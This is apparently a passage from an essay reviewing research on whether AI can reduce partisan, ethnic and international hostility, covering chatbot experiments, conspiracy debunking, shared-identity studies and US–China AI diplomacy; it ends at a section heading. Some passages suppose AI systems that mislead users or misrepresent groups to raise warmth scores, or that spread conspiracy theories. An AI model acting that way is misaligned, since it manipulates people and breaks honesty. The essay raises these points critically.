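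A wider review was more critical. *Prejudice Reduction* (Paluck, Porat and colleagues, 2021) covered 418 experiments of all kinds from 2007 to 2019. Compared with untreated groups, the treatments reduced prejudice by an average of 0.36 standard deviations, where the standard deviation measures how much people's answers vary. On a survey scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), this would move an American's feelings toward Black people by about 8 points. But the smallest studies averaged 0.61 and the largest only 0.19, or about 4 points. That pattern is typical of publication bias, because a small study needs a big effect to reach statistical significance and journals prefer significant results. When the reviewers extended the trend to a hypothetical study with perfect precision, the effect was close to zero.

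The review left out hostility between political parties, which is the subject of most of the AI experiments, so its averages do not apply directly to them. Its warnings still apply, because about three-quarters of the experiments it covered tested brief, cheap treatments whose long-term effects are unknown, and a ten-minute talk with a chatbot is also a brief, cheap treatment.

The reviewers also noticed that several field experiments had changed behaviour without changing attitudes. In one, which Salma Mousa published in 2020, displaced Christians in northern Iraq played in a football league, some on teams with Muslim players. Those with Muslim teammates were more likely to sign up for a mixed team the next season, but were no more comfortable with Muslim strangers. So behaviour may improve without warmer feelings, and an AI might do as much good by organizing a football league as by arguing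 with people about their beliefs.

### Talking to a bot from the other side

People tend to avoid contact with other groups, even though it might improve their opinions of them. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues, 2026) tested a substitute in five experiments with 3,960 American partisans. The substitute, called synthetic contact, is a conversation with an AI that speaks as a typical member of the outgroup.

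The researchers first measured how strongly people wanted to avoid these conversations. They had 608 participants choose repeatedly between a three-minute conversation about immigration with someone from the other party and a period of reflecting on their own death. They adjusted the length of the reflection until each participant found the two equally unattractive, and participants had to go through with their final choice. The break-even point was 9.65 minutes of reflection when the conversation partner was human and 5.06 minutes when it was an AI. Neither number means much by itself, since some people may not mind thinking about death, but the gap suggests that people find a bot a much less forbidding partner.

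The next experiment tested whether the conversation corrects beliefs. Five hundred Democrats and Republicans answered six questions about environmentally conscious shopping on a scale from 1 to 5, and guessed how a typical member of the other party would answer. Democrats thought the average Republican opposed green products, but the average Republican moderately favoured them. Republicans' guesses about Democrats were much more accurate. Each participant then talked for ten minutes with a chatbot instructed to answer as a typical member of the other party. Afterwards, the guesses were 0.39 points more accurate on average, and warmth toward the other party had risen by 4.3 points. Both changes were larger among Democrats, whose first guesses had been less accurate.

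The bots exaggerated each party's views. On the same six questions, the Republican bot scored 3.08 while real Republicans averaged 3.73, and the Democratic bot scored 4.58 while real Democrats averaged 4.15. Lira Luttges and colleagues argue that a guide can still help if it is less wrong than the learner. This fits the Democrats, whose guesses about Republicans were less accurate than the Republican bot. It fits the Republicans less well, because their average guess was already closer to real Democrats than the Democratic bot was, yet they still became more accurate. Perhaps the bot mainly helped the individuals who had been furthest off. The study had no control group, so some of the improvement may have come from answering the same questions twice.

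In a third experiment, this time with control groups, researchers randomly assigned 679 Democrats to interview a Republican bot, debate with an ordinary bot whether cats or dogs are better, or play the arcade game Space Invaders. Those who had interviewed the Republican bot then gave Republicans an average warmth rating of 29.2, compared with 17.0 in the cats-and-dogs group and 17.1 in the Space Invaders group. Chatting with a polite bot is therefore not enough to produce the effect. But 29 is still a cold rating. Participants who had just interviewed a Republican bot could also probably guess why they were then asked how they felt about Republicans, so some may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted.

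The behavioural result is harder to explain as an attempt to please the researchers, because participants again had to do what they chose. After a five-minute chat, either about immigration with a bot from the other party or about cats and dogs, 1,069 Democrats and Republicans chose between three minutes of conversation with a real member of the other party and three minutes of reflecting on death. Of those who had discussed immigration, 67% picked the conversation, against 61% of the others. So the chat changed the decision of about six people in every hundred, and most of the rest would have agreed to talk anyway. The researchers did not test whether the chat reduced support for undemocratic tactics against the other party, which matters more than willingness to talk for three minutes.

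Lira Luttges and colleagues also asked another AI model to rate every conversation. The outgroup bots differed most from the cats-and-dogs bots in expressing views that participants would not have expected from the other side. They were a little less empathic than the cats-and-dogs bot in the three-arm experiment, but friendlier in two later experiments. Whether contact between people reduces hostility seems to depend more on feeling at ease. In an experiment by Erik Santoro and David Broockman, strangers from opposite parties grew less hostile when they discussed their idea of a perfect day, but not when they discussed their disagreements. Lira Luttges and colleagues suggest that people can take in an opponent's views more easily from a bot because they don't worry about losing face in front of it. This is plausible, but they did not test it by varying the bot's friendliness or what it said.

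### Agreement and accuracy

A political opponent usually belongs to the other party and also disagrees with you. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (Kim, Seckin and colleagues, 2026) tested the effects of party and disagreement separately. The researchers asked 1,983 American partisans to pick a political issue and describe their position on it, then randomly assigned each one to a chatbot that claimed to belong to either their own party or the other one, and that either agreed or disagreed with them. The main outcome was affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel toward their own political side and toward the other. It averaged 47.5 points at the start.

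Kim and colleagues used conversations with an ally who agreed as the baseline, reasoning that most political talk is like this. Compared with that baseline, an opponent who agreed reduced the gap by 5.3 points, or about 11%, mostly because participants felt warmer toward the other party. An ally who disagreed reduced it by 3.1 points, mostly because participants felt cooler toward their own party rather than warmer toward the other. An opponent who disagreed also seemed to reduce it, but this effect disappeared when the researchers looked only at participants who had correctly understood the bot's position.

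Participants did not change their own positions in any condition. People therefore seem able to feel better about their opponents while opposing them just as firmly, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to reduce hostility without reducing disagreement.

The agreeing bot is a less reassuring model for correcting false beliefs. It agreed with every participant, so even someone whose view almost no Republican shares would have met a Republican who shared it, and would have left thinking the party was closer to her than before. The experiment did not establish whether such people ended up better informed. A bot can evidently make people feel warmer toward a group by being unrepresentative of it, so an AI company that measured its success by that warmth would have a reason to build misleading bots. A truthful AI could use the same method only by finding real opponents who agree with the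 user about something and reporting honestly how common they are.

In *GroupEnvoy*, Hata, Chujo and colleagues (2026) tried to keep their chatbot, also called GroupEnvoy, faithful by basing it on what real people had said. Three Chinese students at Japanese universities discussed how to prevent conflicts in a fictional international dormitory. The researchers gave the chatbot the transcript, the students' plan and their self-introductions, and it spoke for the three students, in Japanese, while small groups of Japanese students worked on the same task. They instructed it not to agree with proposals that contradicted the transcript, and to warn the Japanese students whenever it was guessing at a view the Chinese students hadn't discussed. Other groups read the same material in a document instead.

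Only 17 Japanese students took part. Their anxiety about dealing with Chinese students fell by 1.17 points on a seven-point scale with the bot and by 0.34 with the document. With so few people, that gap could easily be chance, and none of the differences between the two conditions was statistically significant. Students in both conditions improved on most measures, though it is unclear why, because nobody did the task without any Chinese material. The researchers had wanted students to imagine the Chinese students' point of view themselves, but interviews showed that some left this to the bot. GroupEnvoy's design still deals with two obstacles that the American experiments ignore, since it works between people who share no language and can't so easily turn into a caricature.

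### Wright's objection about motives

Wright argues that bias comes more from tribal motives than from faulty reasoning, which is a reason to expect all of this to fail. On this view, the Democrat's dislike of Republicans causes her mistake about their shopping, rather than resulting from it. If an AI corrects her, she may resist the evidence, or she may accept it and find something else to hold against Republicans, as Keller's patriots find new reasons to admire their country when they need them.

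The best evidence about resistance to correction comes from studies of conspiracy theories. Many psychologists had thought these beliefs were too closely tied to people's motives for a short conversation to change them. In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand published experiments in which believers described a conspiracy theory and their reasons for accepting it, and an AI then argued against those reasons. Belief fell substantially (d = 0.79 and 1.15 in the two experiments) and was still lower two months later.

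To find out why, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, repeated the experiment while removing possible causes one at a time. In the standard version, average confidence in the theory fell from 80.5 to 69.6 on a scale from 0 to 100. It fell by about as much when the AI admitted in advance that it would try to change people's minds, when the researchers presented the exchange as a debate, and when the AI's replies were half as long. But when the AI had to persuade without facts or arguments, and relied on stories and appeals to feeling, confidence fell by only 3.8 points. In a second study, one tailored message achieved an estimated 79% of the effect of a full conversation. (The first study could have missed differences smaller than about half the main effect, so rapport may still help a little.)

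Even the believers with the most at stake became less confident, which would be surprising if motives made people ignore evidence. In the second study, among people who called the theory very important to their view of the world, confidence fell 9.8 points more than in a control group, compared with 14.7 points more among the rest. Among those whose friends and relatives mostly shared the belief, it fell 7.3 points more than in the control group. Costello and colleagues conclude that such beliefs may survive largely because believers rarely meet good evidence against them.

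This counts against the strong form of Wright's objection, but not against a weaker one. A person who drops from 80 to 70 still believes the theory. In the more successful of the two 2026 studies, only 23% of the people who started above the midpoint ended below it. The participants volunteered for online surveys, which the most committed believers may not join. The researchers measured belief in the theories but did not ask how participants felt about those accused in them. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, have since applied the method to theories about current events, but that study also tested beliefs rather than feelings.

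There is less evidence on Wright's other problem, that correcting a belief might not reduce the dislike. In the experiment on shopping, the participants whose guesses were most accurate after the chat also felt warmest, even allowing for where they had started. Lira Luttges and colleagues take this as a sign that better beliefs produce better feelings. But the warmth could have come first. The Democrats had thought too badly of Republicans, so a Democrat who left the chat feeling generous would make kinder guesses, which would also be more accurate. An experiment could separate the two explanations by correcting beliefs that are too flattering. If beliefs change feelings, people should then become less warm as they become more accurate.

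The reviewer Bayesian Investor gives Wright two replies. The first is that teachers of reasoning can work on motives directly. The Center for Applied Rationality, an American organization that runs workshops on clear thinking, found by trial and error that its most useful methods helped people look for their own hidden motives. An AI could presumably coach people to do this too, although the reviewer offers only an impression that the workshops helped, and they were aimed at an unusually willing audience. The second reply is that some recent tribalism comes from the decline of news media, universities and politicians that both sides trusted. If that is right, many people hold false beliefs about opponents because they lack a source they trust, and an AI with a reputation for fairness could become one.

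The reviewer adds that much depends on what AI companies' customers want, and Wright's point is strongest here. A motive that does not prevent people from changing their minds in an experiment can still keep them from starting the conversation at home. Kim and colleagues paid people to talk with a bot that challenged their expectations, and found that they enjoyed it less than talking with an ally who agreed. Participants who met the other party's bot were also less willing to discuss politics again with that party than other participants were with their own, though most people would have expressed the same preference before the experiment.

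### How long the change lasts

The fall in conspiracy beliefs lasted for two months, but the increase in warmth toward the other party faded much faster. In their last experiment, Lira Luttges and colleagues assigned 1,104 Democrats to five minutes with either a Republican bot or the cats-and-dogs bot. The Republican bot raised warmth toward Republicans by 9.75 points more than the cats-and-dogs bot did (d = 0.46). A week later the difference was about one point (d = 0.05), too small to distinguish from zero. The ratings had bunched near the bottom of the scale, which can hide small effects. When the researchers compared people's ranks instead of their scores, about 21% of the original effect remained. Combining this experiment with a follow-up to the Space Invaders experiment gave an effect of 0.12 after a week. Most of that came from the more extreme partisans, but the researchers did not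 detect a difference between extreme and moderate partisans in the test they had planned in advance.

Kim and colleagues questioned 1,627 of their participants again at least four weeks later. Almost all the differences between the groups had gone. The one exception was that people who had met a disagreeing ally still saw their own party as further from their own position. Among people who had met an agreeing opponent, the change in beliefs had faded along with the warmth, so changes in belief did not always outlast changes in feeling.

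This may be because users seldom come across new reasons to doubt the moon landing, but hear new reasons to dislike the other party every day from the news and their friends. Researchers in this field often express their effects as years of political change, and by that measure a 4.3-point increase in warmth reverses eight years of growing animosity. That comparison overstates the effect, which may have mostly faded by the following week.

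Repeated conversations are the obvious remedy, and no one has yet shown what they would do. A calculation gives an idea of what to expect. It is an illustration and rests on three assumptions: every talk adds 0.46 to the effect, whatever remains from earlier talks adds to this in full, and the total shrinks at a steady rate that leaves 11% after a week (0.05 is about 11% of 0.46). If a share s survives from one talk to the next, the effect just after a talk settles at

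0.46 + 0.46s + 0.46s² + … = 0.46 / (1 − s).

With weekly talks, s is 0.11, and the effect levels off at 0.46 / 0.89, or about 0.52. That is only slightly more than a single talk achieves, and the effect falls to about 0.06 before the next talk. With daily talks, s is the seventh root of 0.11, or about 0.73, and the effect levels off near 1.7. If the daily talks stop, the effect falls to about 0.19 after a week and 0.02 after two.

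The weekly result changes little if 21% of the warmth survives each week instead of 11%, with weekly talks still reaching only about 0.58. The daily result depends heavily on how the warmth fades, which two measurements a week apart cannot show. If most of it disappears within hours and only 15% is left the next morning, daily talks level off near 0.54.

The effects of the talks also probably wouldn't keep adding up. An effect of 1.7 is about 36 points on the thermometer. By comparison, Americans' average feelings toward gay people warmed by less than 30 points, a d of 1.09, over three decades of social change between 1984 and 2016. A Democrat who has already learned that Republicans buy green products will learn less from hearing it again. However, people forget more slowly when they meet the same material repeatedly, so the share of the effect that lasts might grow with repetition. The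 calculation also assumes that people keep coming back, which is doubtful given the lower satisfaction in Kim and colleagues' experiment. In any of these versions, the effect vanishes soon after the talks stop, so a lasting change would need almost constant exposure.

People are already constantly exposed to social media feeds that affect how they feel about their political opponents. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in the summer of 2024 with 1,256 American users of X who agreed to install a browser extension that reordered their feeds. An AI model scored political posts for eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party and support for political violence, and flagged those that expressed at least four. After three days without changes, the extension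 spent a week moving flagged posts down some participants' feeds and adding more of them to the feeds of others.

Participants who saw fewer of these posts ended the week 2.1 points warmer toward the other party than their control group, and those who saw more ended it 2.5 points colder. About three-quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X. They also did not use the site measurably less, so a platform might not lose much by making the change. The method doesn't require people to seek out opponents or enjoy meeting them. But it hides hostile posts, some of which may be accurate, and doesn't correct anyone's beliefs. The same extension could make people more hostile just by changing its settings.

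### What a more capable AI might add

A more capable AI would not necessarily have larger effects. The 2024 conspiracy experiments used a version of GPT-4, while the second study in *Just the Facts* used the much more capable GPT-5.2. The effect of GPT-5.2 compared with a control conversation was d = 0.88, between the two results from 2024. This comparison is rough because the samples and procedures differed, but it does not suggest that a better model is much more persuasive when the facts are already available.

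A more capable AI might help most where the facts are hard to get. Anyone can look up what Republicans think of green products, but it is much harder to find out whether a rival government is arming for attack or for defence, which is the kind of question behind Wright's example of the chip restrictions. An AI that could weigh a country's budgets, deployments and internal arguments better than any analyst might correct the beliefs that matter most in international conflicts. It could also represent outgroups more faithfully than the bots in these experiments, across languages and in countries that researchers seldom study. If people also used it as their assistant for everything else, it could provide the constant exposure needed to keep the corrections from fading, though this depends more on how widely people use it than on how capable it is.

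A superintelligence's greater ability would not guarantee that what it told people was accurate. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, found that an AI that misleads people is not inherently less persuasive than one that informs them. But debunking produced more of the large changes in belief, and later corrections undid the damage. An instruction to give only accurate information also made the AI much worse at spreading conspiracy theories, and GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused to spread them. These safeguards depend on whoever builds or instructs the system, and a government that wanted its citizens to fear a neighbouring country would have no reason to keep them.

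Distrust might limit a capable AI too. In the conspiracy experiments, people who trusted AI more changed their minds more, although even those with low trust moved by about 10 points. But the AI had no obvious stake in the matter. People who knew a superintelligence belonged to a rival country might discount its accuracy, as the preschool children in the first section did with the outgroup speaker.

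An honest AI also has nothing left to correct once the Democrat has an accurate picture of Republicans. She may still feel cold toward them because they want laws she considers unjust, and learning more about those laws could even make her colder. An AI could then make her feel warmer only by misleading her or by changing something other than her factual beliefs.

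## Widening the group people identify with

An AI might instead change whom the Democrat counts as "us". If she comes to think of a Republican neighbour mainly as a fellow American, or as another parent at her children's school, she may treat him better while disliking his politics just as much. Psychologists call this recategorization, which means starting to see former outsiders as members of a larger shared group.

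Recategorization changes who benefits from partiality but doesn't remove it. Suppose the voter who chose to save 3 compatriots over 10 foreigners is Spanish, the foreigners are Portuguese, and she starts to think of both groups as fellow Europeans. If she gives every European a weight of 1, saving the Portuguese is worth 10 to her and saving the Spaniards is worth 3, so she votes to save the Portuguese. But she still gives a Moroccan the foreigner's weight of 0.2.

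### The common ingroup identity model

The psychologists Samuel Gaertner and John Dovidio set out the best-known account of this process, the common ingroup identity model, in *Reducing Intergroup Bias* (2000). First, something draws attention to a larger group that includes both sides, such as a shared task, a common name, or a reminder of a category they both belong to. People then picture one group instead of two. Finally, they give the former outsiders the trust and help they already give their own side. This method looks more practical than asking people to be impartial, because nobody has to unlearn favouritism.

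In an experiment published in 1989, Gaertner, Dovidio and colleagues compared merging groups with dissolving them. They formed three-person groups in the laboratory and then paired the groups. Some pairs kept their separate names and seats, some mixed their seats and took a single new name, and in others each person used an individual name. Merging and dissolving the groups both reduced bias, but merging did so mostly by making people like the former outsiders more, while dissolving did so mostly by making them like their former teammates less. An AI that urged people to forget about groups might therefore weaken their friendships without making them like outsiders more.

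Merging groups also causes problems, as Jeboda, Dovidio and Kunst explain in *Can Conversational AI loosen Us-Versus-Them Boundaries?* (2026). Members of a majority tend to treat their own habits as the standard for the larger group. Someone who thinks a real American speaks English at home may come to see an immigrant as an inferior American instead of a foreigner. Minorities may also refuse to give up an identity they value. The dual-identity variant of the model therefore keeps the smaller group inside the larger one, so that a woman can be Mexican and American at once. Minorities tend to prefer this version.

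### A chatbot that argues for a shared identity

Jeboda and colleagues tested whether a chatbot could move people through the steps of the model. They analysed the answers of 658 white, non-Latine American adults. (Latine is a gender-neutral word for people of Latin American descent.) Each participant wrote a sentence or two about how immigrants from Latin America and other Americans should live together, then had five rounds of conversation with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model.

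The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four versions of the bot. The common-identity bot argued that everyone living in the United States belongs to one group with shared challenges and a shared future, and it played down differences. The dual-identity bot argued that being Latin American and being American are compatible and equally important. The separate-identity bot stressed language barriers and conflicting values. The control bot changed the subject to technology in everyday life.

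Compared with the control group, people who had talked to either of the inclusive bots agreed less that Latine immigrants are a separate group from Americans. The effect was about 0.3 standard deviations (d = −0.32 for common identity and −0.29 for dual identity). The dual-identity bot also made people more likely to see immigrants as both American and members of their own groups (d = 0.39). But the common-identity bot did not significantly increase agreement that immigrants are simply Americans, which was its main purpose. (The researchers describe these scales as running from 1 to 5 but report an average of 5.23 on one of them, so the standardized effects are safer to rely on than the raw scores.)

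Little of this carried over into helping. People who had talked to the common-identity bot said they were more willing to act on immigrants' behalf, for instance by petitioning (d = 0.24). No other planned comparison on helping was significant, and an overall test across the four groups showed no difference in willingness to act. The researchers also described three organizations that help immigrants and invited participants to leave an email address for updates. Very few did, and none of the bots significantly changed the number of sign-ups. Most participants had brought up immigrants' legal status, which the bots' arguments did not address, so the conversations may have done little to change the minds of people who draw the line at legal status.

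The common-identity results are also less secure than the others, because the researchers changed their rule for excluding participants. They had planned to exclude anyone who could not identify the bot's main topic afterwards. In the common-identity group, 65% failed this check. Nearly half of those had picked the description of the dual-identity bot, so the researchers accepted that answer too. Independent coders confirmed that the bot had almost always followed its instructions, so participants probably found the two messages hard to tell apart.

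Under the original rule, only about 71 people remained in the common-identity group. Most results stayed the same, but the link between seeing immigrants as less separate and being willing to act for them was no longer statistically significant. Even the looser rule removed about a third of the common-identity group but only 2% of the control group. The people who remained in the common-identity group may have been unusually attentive or receptive, and random assignment was supposed to prevent such differences between the groups.

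The separate-identity bot had no significant effect on any of these measures. Jeboda and colleagues suggest that a single conversation loosens group boundaries more easily than it hardens them. But their analysis of the transcripts found the theme of a shared American identity about as strong in these conversations as in the common-identity ones, so the bot may instead have undercut its own message. A bot that kept to separate identities could do more harm. Nobody questioned the participants again later, and in most similar conversations the effects on feelings have faded within weeks.

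### Shared goals

A shared task may give people the experience of belonging together, which a chatbot can only tell them about. Muzafer Sherif, whose theory of competition Tajfel had set out to test, tried shared tasks in 1954 at a summer camp in Robbers Cave State Park, Oklahoma. His team divided 22 boys aged about 11 into two groups, which named themselves the Rattlers and the Eagles, and kept them apart for roughly a week. The groups then competed in a tournament with prizes only for the winners, and the boys burned each other's flags and raided each other's cabins. Bringing them together for meals and films did not help, and they threw food at each other.

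The researchers then arranged a series of problems that neither group could easily solve alone. When the water supply failed, boys from both groups looked for the blockage. They pooled their money to rent a film. When a truck would not start, they pulled it together with the rope from their tug-of-war. By the end, the share of the Rattlers' friendship choices that went to Eagles had risen from about 6% to 36%, and the share of the Eagles' choices that went to Rattlers from about 8% to 23%.

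Critics have pointed out that the study had no comparison group and that the boys came from very similar backgrounds. Michael Billig, who had worked with Tajfel, argued in 1976 that the camp contained a third group, the researchers, who held all the power. In *The Lost Boys* (2018), the psychologist Gina Perry describes an attempt that Sherif made the year before the study and abandoned. Those boys had made friends before he divided them, and they stayed on good terms even though the staff tried to provoke fights. Together, the two camps suggest that adults in charge can create hostility and then reduce it, but that dividing people and making them compete does not always produce hostility.

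A superintelligence might one day have as much influence over nations as Sherif's staff had over the boys. It would not need to stage problems, because it could look for real ones that rivals can solve only together, such as pollution in a river they share. But the boys cooperated because the truck was too heavy for one group to pull. If a superintelligence could clean the river by itself, the two countries might have less reason to work together, though no experiment has tested this.

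### AI as the common enemy

Sherif found a quicker way to unite rivals in a 1949 camp study, where he had two hostile groups play together against an outside team. It worked for a while, but he did not recommend it, because it replaces one conflict with a larger one. Ronald Reagan also thought a common enemy could unite people, telling the United Nations in 1987 that the world's differences would quickly vanish if it faced an alien threat.

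Some writers now hope that AI could unite people as Reagan imagined an alien threat would. Wright, quoted in Publishers Weekly, says that "shared trepidation" can foster cooperation. An opinion article on Common Dreams calls the threat from AI perhaps "our greatest source of hope", because it may finally convince people that they cannot survive as competing nations and businesses.

The best direct evidence for this comes from *Could a Rising Robot Workforce Make Humans Less Prejudiced?* (2020), in which Joshua Conrad Jackson, Noah Castelo and Kurt Gray reported six studies with 3,312 participants. People who were more anxious about robot workers were less anxious about other human groups. Participants who were made to think about robots taking over jobs expressed less prejudice and were more willing to accept outsiders as leaders or relatives. They also divided wages more equally between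 their own group and others in a simulated economy. Jackson and his colleagues attributed this to "panhumanism", the sense that all humans belong to one group.

These participants were reacting to the idea of robots, and competing with them for jobs seems to have a different effect. Monica Gamez-Djokic and Adam Waytz reported in 2020 that people who worried more about automation tended to view immigration more negatively. In 2021 Massimo Anelli, Italo Colantone and Piero Stanig found that people in 13 western European countries who were more exposed to industrial robots supported the radical right more. The European study was not an experiment, so other differences between people may explain part of the result. Still, a worker who has lost a job to a machine might understandably resent an immigrant who applies for the next one.

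People do not always put all humans on the same side either. In a 2017 experiment, Marlena Fraune, Selma Šabanović and Eliot Smith had participants compete in mixed teams of humans and robots. Participants treated the robots on their own team better than the humans on the other team. An American might likewise feel closer to an AI built in California than to the engineers who built a Chinese one.

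The historian Timothy Garton Ash (2026), in *History of the Present (three weeks ending 23 August 2026)*, fears that even an "AI Hiroshima" would not unite humankind enough to control the danger, though he puts the chance of some AI disaster above 90%. After the real Hiroshima, the Nuclear Non-proliferation Treaty took a quarter of a century to come into force. A handful of governments controlled nuclear technology then, whereas fiercely competing companies are now developing AI. Nuclear rivals also knew that a war would destroy them both, and he sees no equally obvious logic to restrain the United States and China over AI. An AI disaster would also hurt some countries and companies more than others.

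The COVID-19 pandemic gives some support to his doubts. It threatened every country, and scientists responded by cooperating across borders, but many governments restricted exports of medical supplies. Many Americans blamed China for the virus. According to the Pew Research Center, the share of Americans with an unfavourable view of China rose from 60% in 2019 to 73% in the summer of 2020. After an AI disaster, it would be even easier to blame whichever country had built the system.

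### The dialogue between the United States and China

The two leading AI powers have begun to discuss the danger, so their talks are a test of the hope that it will bring rivals together. The talks began before the present alarm. According to Fudan University, the two governments agreed at a summit in San Francisco in November 2023 to discuss AI, and they held a first round in Geneva in May 2024.

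In September 2026, when Xi Jinping visited Washington, they announced a new dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are almost identical except that the White House refers to "Super Intelligence" and the Chinese government to "AI". (Donald Trump prefers "super intelligence" as a name for AI in general, so the title does not mean that the talks concern only systems beyond human ability.)

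On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. But he added that they "should harbor no illusions" about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

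The significance of this agreement is unclear. No written statement from the talks mentions it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and during the same visit Trump said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. The Chinese foreign ministry's account mentions keeping AI under human control but no specific limits on military systems, as Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* points out. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

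Meanwhile the rivalry has intensified. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, and Chinese ministries objected (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). Both countries are also gathering partners. *Handshakes and the ‘Silicon Curtain’*, an editorial in Hong Kong's The Standard, describes Pax Silica, an American-led declaration on AI supply chains with 26 signatories, and the Chinese-led World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which has 37 members. A few countries, such as Kazakhstan, have joined both, so these are not yet closed blocs.

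Shared danger may have helped produce some narrow cooperation here, but there is little sign of a shared identity. Rivals can agree to avoid accidents without liking each other, as Washington and Moscow did when they set up a hotline in 1963. In the same interview in which Bessent praised the agreement on human control, he said American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. He evidently has some fear of AI in general, which gives the two countries a common enemy, and some fear of the rival country's AI, which gives each country another reason to fear the other. The talks also show only how governments behave, and ordinary Americans and Chinese may feel differently.

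### Whether every "us" needs a "them"

If groups hold together only by opposing other groups, a group that included all humans could not hold together, because it would have no outsiders to oppose except perhaps the machines. In 2007, the economists Jung-Kyoo Choi and Samuel Bowles gave this worry an evolutionary basis by simulating small groups of early humans. Each person was either altruistic or selfish toward fellow members, and either hostile or tolerant toward other groups.

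Altruists tend to lose out within their own group, because they make sacrifices for other people. People who are hostile to other groups also lose out, because they miss the gains from dealing with them peacefully. So neither trait was likely to spread by itself. But people with both traits, whom Choi and Bowles called parochial altruists, will risk their lives fighting for their group. Groups with many of them tended to win wars and replace the losers, so the two traits could spread together. In Choi and Bowles's simulations, populations usually ended up either with many parochial altruists and frequent war, or with mostly tolerant but selfish people and little war.

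This result is discouraging for anyone who hopes to remove people's hostility to other groups while keeping their loyalty to their own. But the simulation shows how the two traits could have evolved together, not that they did. Even if they did, people today may be able to have one without the other, just as they can enjoy sugar without needing to store fat for a famine.

The psychologist Marilynn Brewer argued in 1999 that people's attachment to their own group does not depend on hostility to others, and that much discrimination consists of helping insiders rather than harming outsiders. In her view, hatred needs an additional cause, such as a perceived threat, a belief that one's own group is morally superior, or leaders who gain power by stirring up conflict. This fits the minimal group experiments, where people showed bias mostly when they were handing out benefits.

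Nir Halevy, Gary Bornstein and Lilach Sagiv tested Brewer's distinction more directly in 2008. In their game, each player could keep some money, pay it into a pool that helped the player's own group, or pay it into a second pool that helped the group and also took money from a rival group. Hurting the rival group cost nothing extra, but players who gave money away put almost all of it into the harmless pool. The groups were new and had no history of violence, so the result may not apply to people who have already fought a war.

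There is also some evidence that people can identify with the whole world. Nancy Buchan, Brewer and colleagues reported in 2011 on an experiment in six countries in which participants could contribute money to a pool shared with people abroad. Those who identified more strongly with the world contributed more, even after accounting for how much they expected others to give, and their loyalty did not seem to depend on having an enemy.

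But Brewer thinks that people want both to belong to a group and to be distinctive, and a group that includes everyone can satisfy only the first wish. If she is right, "human" will work better as an identity alongside nation or religion than as a replacement for them. The chatbot experiment gives this a little support, since people accepted that immigrants could be both Latin American and American more readily than they accepted a complete merger. An AI designed to encourage people to feel part of humanity might therefore do better if it didn't try to weaken their attachment to their nations and football clubs.

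### When harmony hides unfairness

A shared identity can make an unequal relationship feel friendly without making it fairer. Tamar Saguy, John Dovidio and colleagues called this the irony of harmony in 2009. In their experiment, one group had the power to divide extra course credits between itself and another group. The two groups first discussed either what they had in common or how they differed. Members of the weaker group expected a fairer split after discussing what they had in common, but the stronger group kept just as large a share either way.

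The same researchers found a similar pattern outside the laboratory. Arab citizens of Israel who had more positive contact with Jews tended to see Jews as fairer, and were less supportive of efforts to change their own group's position. In a much larger survey of 69 countries, published in 2020, Tabea Hässler and colleagues found that more contact between groups generally went with greater support for equality among advantaged groups and less support among disadvantaged ones. Contact may therefore win allies for a minority while weakening its own efforts to gain equality.

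An AI that judged its work by how warmly groups felt toward each other would count the course-credit experiment as a success, even though the weaker group gained only a false expectation. A dual identity might reduce this risk, because people who still see the smaller groups can notice when one of them is doing worse. In Jeboda and colleagues' experiment, though, the dual-identity bot hardly changed people's willingness to act on immigrants' behalf (d = 0.05).

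## Settling disputes and removing reasons to fight

Two countries can know the truth about each other, and even think of each other as fellow Europeans, and still go to war over land they both want. To prevent such a war, an AI would have to find a settlement that both sides would accept and keep. How difficult that is depends on why people fight even though fighting leaves everyone involved worse off.

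### The bargaining range

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, set aside leaders who are irrational or who profit from wars while other people suffer the harm, and asked whether two sensible governments could still end up fighting. Both would have done better to agree beforehand on the result the war produced and skip the fighting. An explanation therefore has to show what stopped them from agreeing, not just that each expected to gain more than it lost.

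Suppose countries A and B both claim a territory worth 100. If they fight, A has a 0.6 chance of winning all of it, and each side suffers losses worth 15 whoever wins. A can then expect 0.6 × 100 − 15 = 45 from fighting, and B can expect 0.4 × 100 − 15 = 25. A will prefer any settlement that gives it more than 45. B will prefer any that leaves it more than 25, which means giving A less than 75. So every split that gives A between 45 and 75 is better for both countries than war. Fearon calls this the bargaining range, and its width of 30 equals the two countries' combined losses from war.

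Tribal hostility narrows the range of settlements that both countries prefer to war. If each country counts every unit the other loses as worth half a unit to itself, war is worth 45 − 0.5 × 25 = 32.5 to A, and A needs at least 55 from a settlement to match that (55 − 0.5 × 45 = 32.5). By the same reasoning, B will let A have at most 65. The range shrinks from 30 to 10, and it would disappear if each country valued the other's losses as highly as its own gains. Anything that reduces hostility therefore makes a mediator's work easier. But a range exists even between countries that dislike each other a good deal, so dislike alone doesn't explain most wars.

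### When each side expects to win

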